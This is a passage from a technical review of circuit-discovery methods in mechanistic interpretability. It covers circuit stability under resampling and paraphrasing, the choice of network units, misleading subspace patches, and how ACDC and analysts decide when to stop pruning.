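| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 |

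Surprisingly, paraphrasing disturbs the circuits less than resampling. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in meaning. A reworded set may also keep every underlying case, whereas a bootstrap copy drops over a third of them.

Neither explanation accounts for the newly generated datasets. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new samples, so new datasets of the same size from the same source should give circuits that vary about as much as the bootstrap circuits. They varied much less, which suggests that the datasets differed in some other way, perhaps in size or composition. The error rates also suggest this, since resampling alone would be unlikely to quadruple the error. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap, but on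 only 15% with new datasets and 16% with paraphrases.

On the date-range task, the errors were similar under all three changes, but the bootstrap still gave the lowest overlap. In Llama-3.2-1B, overlap was 0.42 under the bootstrap and 0.64 under paraphrasing. So the gap may be partly real, but the averages don't show that paraphrasing is generally the milder change.

High overlap can also be trivial. The bootstrap circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small overlapped perfectly, which raises the average in the table, but the circuit Méloux and colleagues found for this task with the same default settings had only one edge. They did not try to paraphrase the prompts for this task because the prompts were so simple.

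### How much of the instability comes from the method

Some of the variation under resampling comes from the way the search scores edges. The version of EAP that Méloux and colleagues used moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ small steps. With $a^k$ for the activation at step $k$ and $g^k$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to it, the score is

$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

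This treats the activation as if it changed by the same amount at every step. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose weighting each gradient by the change that actually occurred:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

Suppose the activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 1 in the second, and the gradient is 5 at the start of the first step and 1 at the start of the second. The older formula gives 3, and the new one gives 1, which is the better estimate because the activation changed only when the gradient was 1.

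Wu and colleagues tested both formulas on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. The circuits overlapped more under the new formula than under the old one, or about as much. Since both formulas received the same prompts, any gain shows that part of the earlier instability came from the scoring method, not the model.

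Chen and colleagues' experiment with names probably mixes the two sources as well. They changed only the names in IOI prompts (John and Mary became Alice and Bob, for example) and ran EAP, which always gives the same circuit for the same prompts. The circuits differed, and they overlapped less as they grew. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that EAP does not find a stable mechanism, since the names are irrelevant to the task. But the higher overlap in small circuits suggests that the top-ranked edges are most likely to survive a change of names, and that much of the disagreement concerns weaker edges, which a noisy estimate could easily reorder.

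Circuit scores varied widely from prompt to prompt even when Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, which should fit every prompt as well as possible. They measured how far faithfulness was from its ideal value of 1. This distance reached 20 for one agreement prompt, although most prompts from the same template scored well. The worst values came from prompts where the full model's own effect was close to zero, which made the denominator small. The wide spread that Miller and colleagues found for the IOI circuit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model uses a different mechanism for some prompts.

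### Circuits that follow the template

Wu and colleagues found a much sharper division between templates. For subject-verb agreement they used 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. These three show the range:

| Frame | Example | The verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| The [noun] | The author | The last word |
| The [noun] from the [nouns] | The author from the cities | The earlier noun |
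| The [nouns] said the [noun] | The authors said the king | The last word |

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts across the templates, found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt, and compared every pair. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. They report that circuits also depended on the template in IOI, and in a second model, Pythia-160M. Franco and colleagues, also in 2026, observed the same dependence with a different search method.

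One possible reason for the split is the subject's position. In "The author", the last word determines the verb, so the information is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. In "The author from the cities", attention heads have to move that information from an earlier position, past the plural noun "cities". A linguist would call both subject-verb agreement, but the model may need quite different components for them.

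Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, whereas Méloux and colleagues, who found an overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing, compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict, because averaging can hide differences between templates if each dataset contains a similar mixture of them. In addition, Wu and colleagues found the two groups on subject-verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

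If templates use different circuits, a search pooled across them can misrepresent all of them. Suppose one edge scores 1 on one template and 0 on nine others, while a second edge scores 0.15 on all ten. Their averages are 0.10 and 0.15, so a search that can keep only one of them keeps the second, although the first matters far more on the template that uses it. The resulting circuit can have a good average score and still omit the most important connection for some prompts.

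### Variation as a finding

One reply is that the model really uses different mechanisms for different templates, so an analyst who reports the difference has learned something about the model. Along these lines, Franco and colleagues propose looking for circuits by template instead of by task.

The reply is plausible for subject-verb agreement. If the division were only noise, circuits for prompts in the same group should differ about as much as circuits for prompts in different groups, and they don't. The reply is much less plausible when only the names change, because the problem stays the same. It cannot apply to the bootstrap, because the prompts in every copy come from the same original set. Variation between templates is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the variation from resampling within one template.

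Bayat Makou and colleagues found largely interchangeable circuits for common and rare words, which suggests that even circuits with clearly different edges may share a mechanism. An analyst who thinks two templates use different mechanisms should therefore run each circuit on the other template's prompts. Wu and colleagues took a circuit found on one prompt and patched it to encourage plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. This single case shows that a circuit's effect on one prompt can reverse on another, but not how common such failures are.

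Wu and colleagues accept that the variation is real but regard it as a defect in current models. They informally describe a task as a set of prompts that a person could solve with one algorithm, so by that definition a model that uses several has redundant ones. They also tested whether models trained to have few nonzero weights would merge their circuits. As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but circuits for unrelated tasks showed a similar increase. The overlap could have grown simply because a smaller network has fewer parts for circuits to use.

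Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task as people define it, because nobody can list every template. They suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This might describe the model better, but it would make "one circuit per task" true by definition. An analyst could also assign any prompt on which the circuit fails to a different task, much as an analyst can explain away a conflicting ablation.

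To avoid that, the analyst needs a criterion for grouping prompts that doesn't depend on the circuit's score. For agreement, the analyst could group prompts by the position of the subject, use that position to predict which circuit a new sentence frame will use, and then check the prediction. For IOI, the analyst could list the sentences that the explanation should cover, including some outside the 15 templates, before measuring how well the 26 heads do on them.

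## How finely the network is divided

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small as 26 attention heads. They could have used whole layers, individual connections or neurons instead. This choice of how finely to divide the network determines what an explanation can include and how many other circuits the analyst could have reported.

### The units

The table runs roughly from coarse to fine, with counts for GPT-2 small.

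| Unit | What it can express | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | How deep in the network a behaviour arises | 12 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Which part of a layer matters | 156 |
| Separate query, key and value inputs | Whether a signal changes where a head attends or what it copies | 432 |
| Edges | Which earlier component sends the signal | 32,491 |
| Whole paths | The full route of a signal from input to output | About 3 × 10²² |
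| Token positions | Where in the prompt a component or edge matters | Multiplies the counts above |
| Neurons | Which part of an MLP block matters | 36,864 |
| Learned features | Patterns spread across many neurons | Set by the analyst |
| Subspaces | Any direction in a component's activations | Unlimited |

The IOI explanation depends on separating a head's query, key and value inputs. The S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers, so they change where those heads attend, not what they copy. An analyst who treated each head's input as a single unit could tell that the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers, but not how.

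Edges are more specific than heads because two heads can each matter while the connection between them does not. When Conmy and colleagues compared search methods, they converted head-level results into edges by including every edge between two important components. Miller and colleagues point out that this conversion may make it impossible to rank the edges correctly.

Analysts also choose what counts as an edge. Wang and colleagues reasoned that IOI mainly requires moving information between tokens, so they treated only heads as nodes and counted the MLP blocks as part of the connections between heads. One of their edges can therefore run through several MLP blocks, whereas Conmy and colleagues' graph treats each of those blocks as a node.

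Unlike a list of edges, a list of paths can specify which of a component's inputs matter for which of its outputs. Suppose component C receives signals from A and B and sends its output to D and E. If only D uses the information from A, and only E uses the information from B, the analyst has to list two paths, A–C–D and B–C–E, because a list of the four edges would also allow A–C–E and B–C–D. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their experiments. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can skip the heads or enter one of 12 heads by any of three inputs, and then either skip or enter the MLP block. That makes 37 × 2 = 74 options per layer and 74¹² paths in all.

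Analysts can divide any of these units further by token position. The example prompt about Mary and John has 14 tokens, so 144 heads become 2,016 combinations of head and position.

Analysts can divide a component into neurons, features or subspaces. An MLP block can look irrelevant as a whole while some of its neurons push the answer up and others push it down. But individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so some analysts train a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. These directions are the learned features, and the analyst decides how long the list is. A subspace is more general. The simplest is a single direction, which can match a neuron or a learned feature, or be any other mixture of neurons.

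### Counting the room to fit

Every choice of heads corresponds to some set of edges, but most sets of edges do not correspond to any choice of heads. Finer units therefore keep all the old candidates and add many new ones. One way to measure the room they give an analyst is to count the bits, or yes-or-no answers, needed to pick out one circuit of a given size:

$$\log_2 \binom{144}{26} \approx 95 \qquad\qquad \log_2 \binom{32{,}491}{200} \approx 1{,}750$$

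The first figure is for choosing 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The second is for choosing 200 of its 32,491 edges. The median size of the accepted circuits in Mahale's grid is 200 edges.

Most of those edges lead into attention heads. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs, and each input can receive signals from the initial encoding and from the 13 components in every earlier layer. This gives 31,320 edges into heads over the whole model. The MLP blocks receive another 1,014 and the output receives 157. If the analyst treated each head's three inputs as one, the total would be 11,611.

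A longer description needs more evidence because more wrong descriptions could pass any given test. There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 heads. If each wrong choice had one chance in a thousand of passing a test, about 3 × 10²⁵ of them would pass. Suppose instead that the analyst runs independent tests, each of which a wrong circuit passes half the time. The analyst would need about 95 tests to reduce the expected number of wrong 26-head sets that pass every test to one, and about 1,750 tests for sets of 200 edges.

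A single faithfulness score provides far less information than this. A score reported to the nearest percent between 0 and 100 has 101 possible values, so it provides at most 6.7 bits. Analysts also have other evidence, including the separate effects of thousands of edges on many prompts.

The count also overstates the difficulty in two ways. First, many candidates differ from the best circuit by one unimportant edge, and few readers would mind which of them the analyst reported. Second, regularities can shorten a circuit's description. "Every edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover's query" specifies 12 edges and is much shorter than a list of 12 unrelated ones.

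Assigning each of the 26 heads to one of seven classes can add as many as 73 more bits, and the faithfulness score tests none of them.

### Testing one circuit in different units

Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges but measured the 87% by ablating whole heads. Ablating the heads outside a circuit keeps all connections between the heads inside it, including ones the explanation does not mention. Ablating the edges outside the circuit also removes the unmentioned connections, so it restricts the signal more.

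The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ran the stricter test, though one might expect it to fall. With mean ablation at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median over prompts was well above 100%. They find this concerning because this test represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis better than any other they ran. The 87% is a ratio of averages and can't be compared directly with a median, but Miller and colleagues scored heads and edges in the same way.

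Some of the unlisted connections probably work against the right answer. The full model includes them, which would explain why it separates the two names less than the edge circuit does. If so, the circuit omits part of the process that produces the model's average logit difference of 3.56.

Token positions had a similar effect. When Miller and colleagues ignored them, the circuit's parts stayed intact throughout the prompt. This left more of the model intact and consistently lowered the scores.

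The docstring circuit, by contrast, scored poorly when Miller and colleagues restricted it to its stated positions. Heimersheim and Janiak had specified those positions, along with edges, but used neither when they tested the circuit. The poor score suggests that the circuit's heads contribute significantly at other positions. A stricter test can therefore raise one circuit's score and lower another's. No standard correction would convert a score in one unit into a score in another.

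Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much a looser test can add. Their strict test kept only the edges the search had selected, while their looser test kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has 500 outgoing edges and the search selected one, the looser test also keeps the other 499.

In Pythia-1.4B, the looser test raised accuracy by 85 percentage points, from about 12%. The smallest increase was 22 points, in Pythia-70M. These figures cover only the edges shared by the circuits from all five input conditions, a core that is incomplete by design. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B were already about 88% accurate under the strict test, so the looser test could have added at most 12 points. The looser test can inflate accuracy most when much of a circuit is missing, which is when readers most need to see a low score.

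### How patching a direction can mislead

Subspaces are the hardest case because an analyst can choose from infinitely many directions. To patch a direction, the analyst changes only the part of an activation that lies along it:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (p' - p)\,v$$

Here $a$ is the activation in the current run, $v$ is a unit vector that gives the direction, and $p$ and $p'$ are the amounts of $v$ in the current run's activation and in another run's. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to optimize $v$ so that patching along it produces the desired output.

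*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass this test even if the model does not normally use it. Its toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second, which is always $x$. The first hidden value is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

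Suppose the analyst runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, along a direction that mixes the first two hidden values equally:

1. The hidden values are $(1, 0, 1)$ in the current run and $(5, 0, 5)$ in the other.
2. The two runs differ along the chosen direction only because the disconnected value differs.
3. The patch spreads this difference over both values in the direction, adding 2 to each, so the hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$.
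4. The dormant value is now 2, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The patch activates a normally silent pathway by using a difference that doesn't otherwise affect the output. This produces the same output as patching the third value, so the direction wrongly appears to carry the signal.

This can easily happen in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first in an IOI prompt. They searched the MLP block in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and the residual stream just after it. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name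 on average.

| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had a large effect. No direction there is disconnected from everything downstream, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the patched direction that does not affect the name movers' queries. In the MLP block, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model give the right name.

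Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on names, objects, places and templates that were not used to fit them with DAS. The MLP direction still worked, so testing on new prompts did not reveal the problem. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP block's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so a successful patch in this block is very weak evidence that the trained weights do.

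They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where patching one direction could change the city the model gave for the Eiffel Tower. They also showed that such patches are closely related to a popular method of editing facts by changing an MLP block's weights. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

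The group that developed DAS objected to the word "illusion". *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that Makelov and colleagues' test would reject even $(0, 0, 1)$, the direction that plainly carries the signal in the toy network. Part of this direction has no effect on the output, and removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. If the analyst patches only what is left, the output in the example above is 1.8 instead of 5, so 80% of the effect disappears.

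This argument depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch gives exactly 5. Wu, Geiger and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but this result weakens it. Even with rescaling, the test cannot tell good directions from bad ones in this example. Only one direction in the hidden layer can affect the network's single output, so the misleading direction reduces to the same vector once its disconnected part is removed, and it also gives 5.

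They argue more broadly that the directions in which inputs make a model's activations vary can overlap with directions that later parts of the model ignore. A direction that the model really uses can therefore have a large disconnected part. On this view, Makelov and colleagues discovered a fact about how the network represents information, and a good method should be able to find such facts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. The patch in the MLP block made GPT-2 small switch to the wrong name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a fall of about 50% in the logit difference can be trivial, such as when the right answer's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

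The IOI result is larger than that example suggests. The average logit difference is about 3.5, so a 47% fall takes the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 down to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, and that three such components together would reliably change the answer.

The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reply that such a direction may only return the other prompt's answer and would probably not work for any other fact. This objection does not apply to the IOI experiment, which used new names and templates.

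The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the IOI search and switched the answer on 70% of prompts in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The groups disagree about what a successful patch in the MLP block would mean. The block might contain two subspaces that both encode the order of the names but normally cancel out, so that patching only one of them reveals a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out for any particular block. They consider it unlikely in general, because their argument implies that such a direction exists in almost every MLP block between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those blocks took part.

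A more basic disagreement is whether heads and MLP blocks are natural units at all. Makelov and colleagues show that after a rotation of the toy network's hidden layer, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They accept that the labels are arbitrary in that network, but reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix activations from different components, and that heads and MLP blocks seem to do different kinds of work. This is a reasonable argument for keeping them separate, but it relies on the findings of earlier circuit studies, which had already divided the network into heads and MLP blocks.

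The reply also includes an experiment on the IOI circuit whose result depends on the choice of unit. Wu, Geiger and colleagues looked for the order of the names in each layer 8 head separately, and no single head could change the answer on any prompt. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads, together changed the answer on fewer than 20% of prompts. The combined output of all the heads changed it on about 48%. Wu, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across many heads. The result may be partly due to their metric, which counts only complete switches, so a head that moved the logit difference halfway on every prompt would score 0%.

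### Testing a circuit in the units of the claim

Miller and colleagues' rule is that analysts should test a circuit in the units they use to describe it. The original tests of both the IOI and docstring circuits were too coarse by this rule. The IOI score of 87% supports a claim about a set of heads at certain positions, but not about the connections between them.

The rule does not determine which units to use. An analyst who sees the scores first could describe the IOI circuit as heads or as edges, whichever scores better, and still follow the rule. Claims about whole paths are often impractical to test path by path because there are too many paths.

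Stories also tend to describe smaller units than circuits do. For example, the claim that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on mainly a name's position is about only part of those heads' output, so Wang and colleagues had to test it with separate experiments.

Even a test in the right units may not be enough. Makelov and colleagues patched exactly the direction they were testing in the layer 8 MLP block, as the rule requires, and the logit difference fell. The result first looked suspicious because the block as a whole had little effect on the task. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, where a patch is less likely to activate a dormant pathway, and checking which components write to a direction and which read from it. If a direction matters but its component doesn't, the analyst should have to show that something else in the component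 normally cancels the direction out.

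## When the search for a circuit stops

After choosing the ablation, metric, prompts and units, an analyst still has to decide when to stop adding or removing parts of the circuit, when to stop trying other methods, and when to stop questioning the interpretation. Each of these decisions affects what the published explanation claims.

Conmy and colleagues reviewed several earlier circuit projects and described a common workflow. Researchers pick a behaviour, a metric and a level of detail, then run patching experiments to remove as many parts of the model as possible. They repeat the process with a slightly different dataset or level of detail "until they are satisfied" with the explanation. This is normal exploratory work, but whether researchers are satisfied depends on the results, and they will probably stop sooner when a circuit fits their expectations.

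### The comparison with optional stopping

Statisticians use the term "optional stopping" for collecting data until the result is significant, as the researchers did in the Beatles experiment. If there is no real effect and a researcher tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. That chance approaches 100% as the number of batches grows.

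An analyst can try one search method after another and stop when the result looks right. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC, their automated search, on behaviours that other researchers had already explained, and measured how well it separated the edges of the known circuit from all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the "greater than" task, ACDC scored 0.853 when it used KL divergence and 0.461 when it used the task's own metric. They published both figures. Someone who tried both metrics privately would have known to stop at KL divergence, because it produced the expected circuit. When nobody has yet explained a behaviour, an analyst can only decide when to stop by looking for a good score and a plausible story.

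The parallel between repeated significance testing and pruning a circuit is limited. With a 5% test, statisticians can work out how much each look at the data adds to the error rate and tighten the cut-offs to keep the total at 5%. Analysts can't make the same correction when they prune a circuit and repeatedly check it against a 90% faithfulness threshold, because that threshold has no known error rate.

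A pruning search can also always meet its threshold, because it starts from the full network, which recovers 100% of its own behaviour. Senthil Kumar, whose method trains a model to rely on fewer edges while pruning it, showed this with two controls. When the method removed edges in random order, the circuits still met the accuracy requirement, but they were a median of 50 times larger than the normal ones. When it tried to remove the most important edges first, it removed none and returned the starting graph, which also passed. The size of a passing circuit is therefore more informative than the fact that it passes.

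A circuit analyst can usually continue past the stopping point and publish the scores at every circuit size, whereas a researcher who stops collecting data can't show what the next hundred participants would have done.

### How ACDC prunes a graph

Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC to replace the manual pruning. The analyst supplies the graph, a set of prompts with corrupted counterparts, and a threshold $\tau$. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

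1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current subgraph $H$, and go to the output node.
2. Take one edge that enters this node and replace its activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted activations.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of this reduced subgraph, $H_{\text{new}}$.
4. Delete the edge permanently if $D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$. Otherwise restore it.
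5. Repeat for every other edge into the node, then move to the next node back, until no nodes remain.

Working backwards saves effort because a component that has lost all its outgoing edges cannot affect the output, so its incoming edges all fall below the threshold.

The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, because many small losses can add up. The docstring task shows how much this matters:

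| Threshold | Edges kept | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

At the higher threshold, the final divergence was more than twelve times the most that any one removal could add. The 34-edge circuit closely resembled the 37-edge circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed by hand, which Conmy and colleagues count in its favour. But its logit difference was negative, meaning that on average it favoured wrong argument names over the right one. The hand-made circuit did about as badly, at −1.6. A circuit can do the task with fewer than 258 edges. When ACDC used logit difference instead of KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.067, it kept 98 edges and reached a logit difference of 0.32.

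On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 left nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified. A threshold of 0.00398 left 443 edges, including the negative name movers and several heads that the IOI explanation does not mention. Only the second run separated each head's query, key and value inputs, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.

It is hard to say whether the unexplained heads are mistakes. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made circuits probably include superfluous edges and miss important ones. A comparison with such a circuit counts every additional head as an error, even if the people who made the circuit stopped searching too early.

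### One curve, three stories

In a hypothetical example, an analyst ranks a model's attention heads by their importance for a task similar to indirect object identification (IOI), then adds them to a circuit in that order.

| Heads kept | Logit difference recovered | What the latest heads seem to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | Copy a name into the output |
| 9 | 91% | Signal which name occurs twice |
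| 14 | 93% | Signal the same thing more weakly |
| 20 | 95% | Respond to the order of the names |
| 30 | 96% | Nothing identifiable |

With a threshold of 80%, the analyst stops at 4 heads and reports that the model copies a name it attends to. With 90%, the circuit has 9 heads, and the analyst reports that the model finds the repeated name and copies the other one. With 95%, the circuit has 20 heads, and the analyst reports that the model combines two cues, repetition and order. Swapping the names should make a difference under the third explanation but not under the second. A reader would accept any of these thresholds without comment because they are all round numbers.

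The size of the circuit is most sensitive to the threshold where the curve is flat. Each head added between 4 and 9 contributes 2 percentage points, while the ten heads added between 20 and 30 contribute only one point in total. Senthil Kumar found that accuracy in real models often stays flat through many rounds of pruning and then drops sharply. That drop is a less arbitrary place to stop than a round-number threshold, because any threshold along it gives a circuit of nearly the same size.

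Published searches for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small have stopped at very different sizes. Wang and colleagues stopped at 26 heads, and ACDC stopped at nine. Senthil Kumar's conventional search on the unaltered model needed 61 heads to match the accuracy of the circuit from the trained model. The searches also differ in other ways, and circuit size itself makes specifications harder to compare.

A defender might reply that the smaller circuits are summaries of the larger ones, much as a map of a country leaves out its villages. This is true if the analyst ranks the parts once and cuts the list at different places. ACDC does not work that way, because each removal changes what the next one costs. Suppose two edges, A and B, can largely stand in for each other:

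| Edges removed | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| A | 0.03 |
| B | 0.005 |
| Both | 1.00 |

If ACDC visits A first with a threshold of 0.05, it deletes A and then keeps B, because removing B as well would add 0.97. With a threshold of 0.01, it keeps A and then deletes B, which adds only 0.005. The lower threshold gives a circuit of the same size that shares no edges with the first.

### The order of the visits

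The order matters for the same two edges because, with the threshold at 0.05, ACDC removes whichever one it visits first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer where either of two heads was enough to produce the output. ACDC deleted the head it reached first, although the correct circuit contains both.

Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their numbering is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer. They ran ACDC on IOI in GPT-2 small and kept the threshold at 0.00398.

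| Ablation type | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

Under resampling, 174 of the 608 edges appeared in every circuit. About half the edges in a typical circuit were missing from at least one other circuit, and a paper based on a single run would have presented these edges the same way as the shared ones. Under zero ablation, the shared edges made up only about a seventh of a typical circuit.

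Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that no single circuit underlies the task. The 174 shared edges are some evidence against this, since two random sets of 353 edges would share only about four. The counts also depend on how many orderings were compared, because each further run can only shrink the shared set and enlarge the combined one. The results suggest a stable core of edges, plus others that can replace one another.

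Conmy and colleagues normally visited heads from the highest number to the lowest. For induction, a task in which a model repeats an earlier sequence, they reversed the order because they found that this gave better results. They disclosed the change, and it probably had little effect on their conclusions. Still, it is a documented case of analysts choosing a setting after seeing the results, and there is little other direct evidence of this in circuit research.

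### Where the IOI search could have ended

Wang and colleagues did not prune to a threshold. They judged their circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. With $F$ for the average logit difference, $M$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit and $K$ for a set of heads that the analyst also ablates, the last two criteria are:

- Completeness: for every $K$ within $C$, the gap $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
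- Minimality: for every head $v$ in $C$, there is some $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Analysts add heads to make a circuit complete and remove them to make it minimal. Completeness is more demanding because it has to hold for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, whereas a head satisfies minimality if the analyst can find a single $K$ that makes it matter. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. Testing a sample can reveal a set that violates completeness, but it can't establish that none exists.

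The backup name movers entered the circuit through a comparison of this kind. Let $K$ be the three name movers. Removing them barely affected the full model, but the performance of a circuit with no other heads to copy the name would presumably have dropped to near zero, leaving a very large gap between the two. Including the eight backups closes much of that gap. The backups contribute little in a normal run, but they also pass the minimality test because they matter once the name movers are removed.

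The next table shows what the researchers could have claimed if they had stopped at each of three points. The rows follow the order of the argument, which may not be the order in which they did the work.

| Circuit at the stop | Possible claim | Result of the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | The behaviour depends on three heads that copy the name | The model managed almost as well without them |
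| 13 heads | A single chain of heads finds the repeated name and copies the other | The circuit did badly when whole classes of heads were missing |
| 26 heads | The chain has backups that take over when needed | A targeted search found heads whose removal produced a gap of 3.09 |

An analyst who stopped at the first or second row would have had an incomplete list and would have wrongly predicted that the model fails without the name movers.

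A faithfulness threshold would not have kept the search going past 13 heads. The 13-head circuit matched the model's logit difference more closely than the 26-head one, so analysts who stopped at the smallest circuit scoring 90% would have chosen it and concluded that adding the other heads made the circuit worse. Wang and colleagues continued because they asked what would happen if the circuit's main heads were missing, which the score does not measure.

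They also stopped before the circuit had met their own criteria, and they acknowledge in their abstract that gaps remain. No rule set the stopping point at 26 heads. If they had done the targeted search first, they might have kept looking and added more classes of heads to their explanation.

### Whether a smaller circuit would do

Stopping when nothing more can be removed can mean several things, though it seems less arbitrary than stopping at a percentage. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a toy network that must output the bit $x_2$. The network combines its components by exclusive-or, written $\oplus$, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1.

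A circuit might have three components that output $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is correct. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so a search that tests components one at a time would stop there. But removing both copies of $x_1$ together leaves a single component that produces the correct result.

A stricter test is to try removing every possible combination of components. The pair $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$ passes this test, because the two together give $x_2$ but neither does alone. Yet the pair is twice as large as the smallest circuit and shares no component with it. An analyst who removes everything removable can therefore end up with one of several circuits.

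Senthil Kumar ran the stricter test, which checks every subset of a circuit's edges, on real language models. Only 19 of the 96 circuits, those with at most 13 edges, were small enough for this. In this test, a subset counted as faithful if its accuracy was within 5 percentage points of the full graph's.

- Eleven of the 19 circuits contained no smaller faithful subset.
- Seven contained between one and three removable edges.
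- In the remaining case, the search had kept 12 edges where 3 were enough.

All 19 circuits came from models that Senthil Kumar had trained to concentrate the behaviour. The matching circuits from unaltered models had at least 68 edges, and therefore at least about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets, so nobody could run the test on them. The test also covered only subsets of each circuit, so a circuit can pass, like the pair in the toy network, even when a smaller one exists elsewhere in the model.

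In at least half of the circuits from unaltered models, removing any single edge lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. The edges may still matter jointly, but testing them one at a time would give an analyst little guidance on where to stop.

### Scoring a method at every size

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) compares search methods without a chosen stopping point. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark, in which entrants submitted either several circuits of different sizes or an importance score for every component. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and takes the area under the resulting curve.

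Here is an invented example with two methods:

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Faithfulness, method B | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

If straight lines join the points, the areas are 0.855 for A and 0.825 for B, so A wins. Entrants can't improve their rank by reporting only the size at which their method looks best. *MIB* also keeps a private set of test prompts for the final scores, which makes it harder to gain by adjusting a method until it happens to do well on the public prompts.

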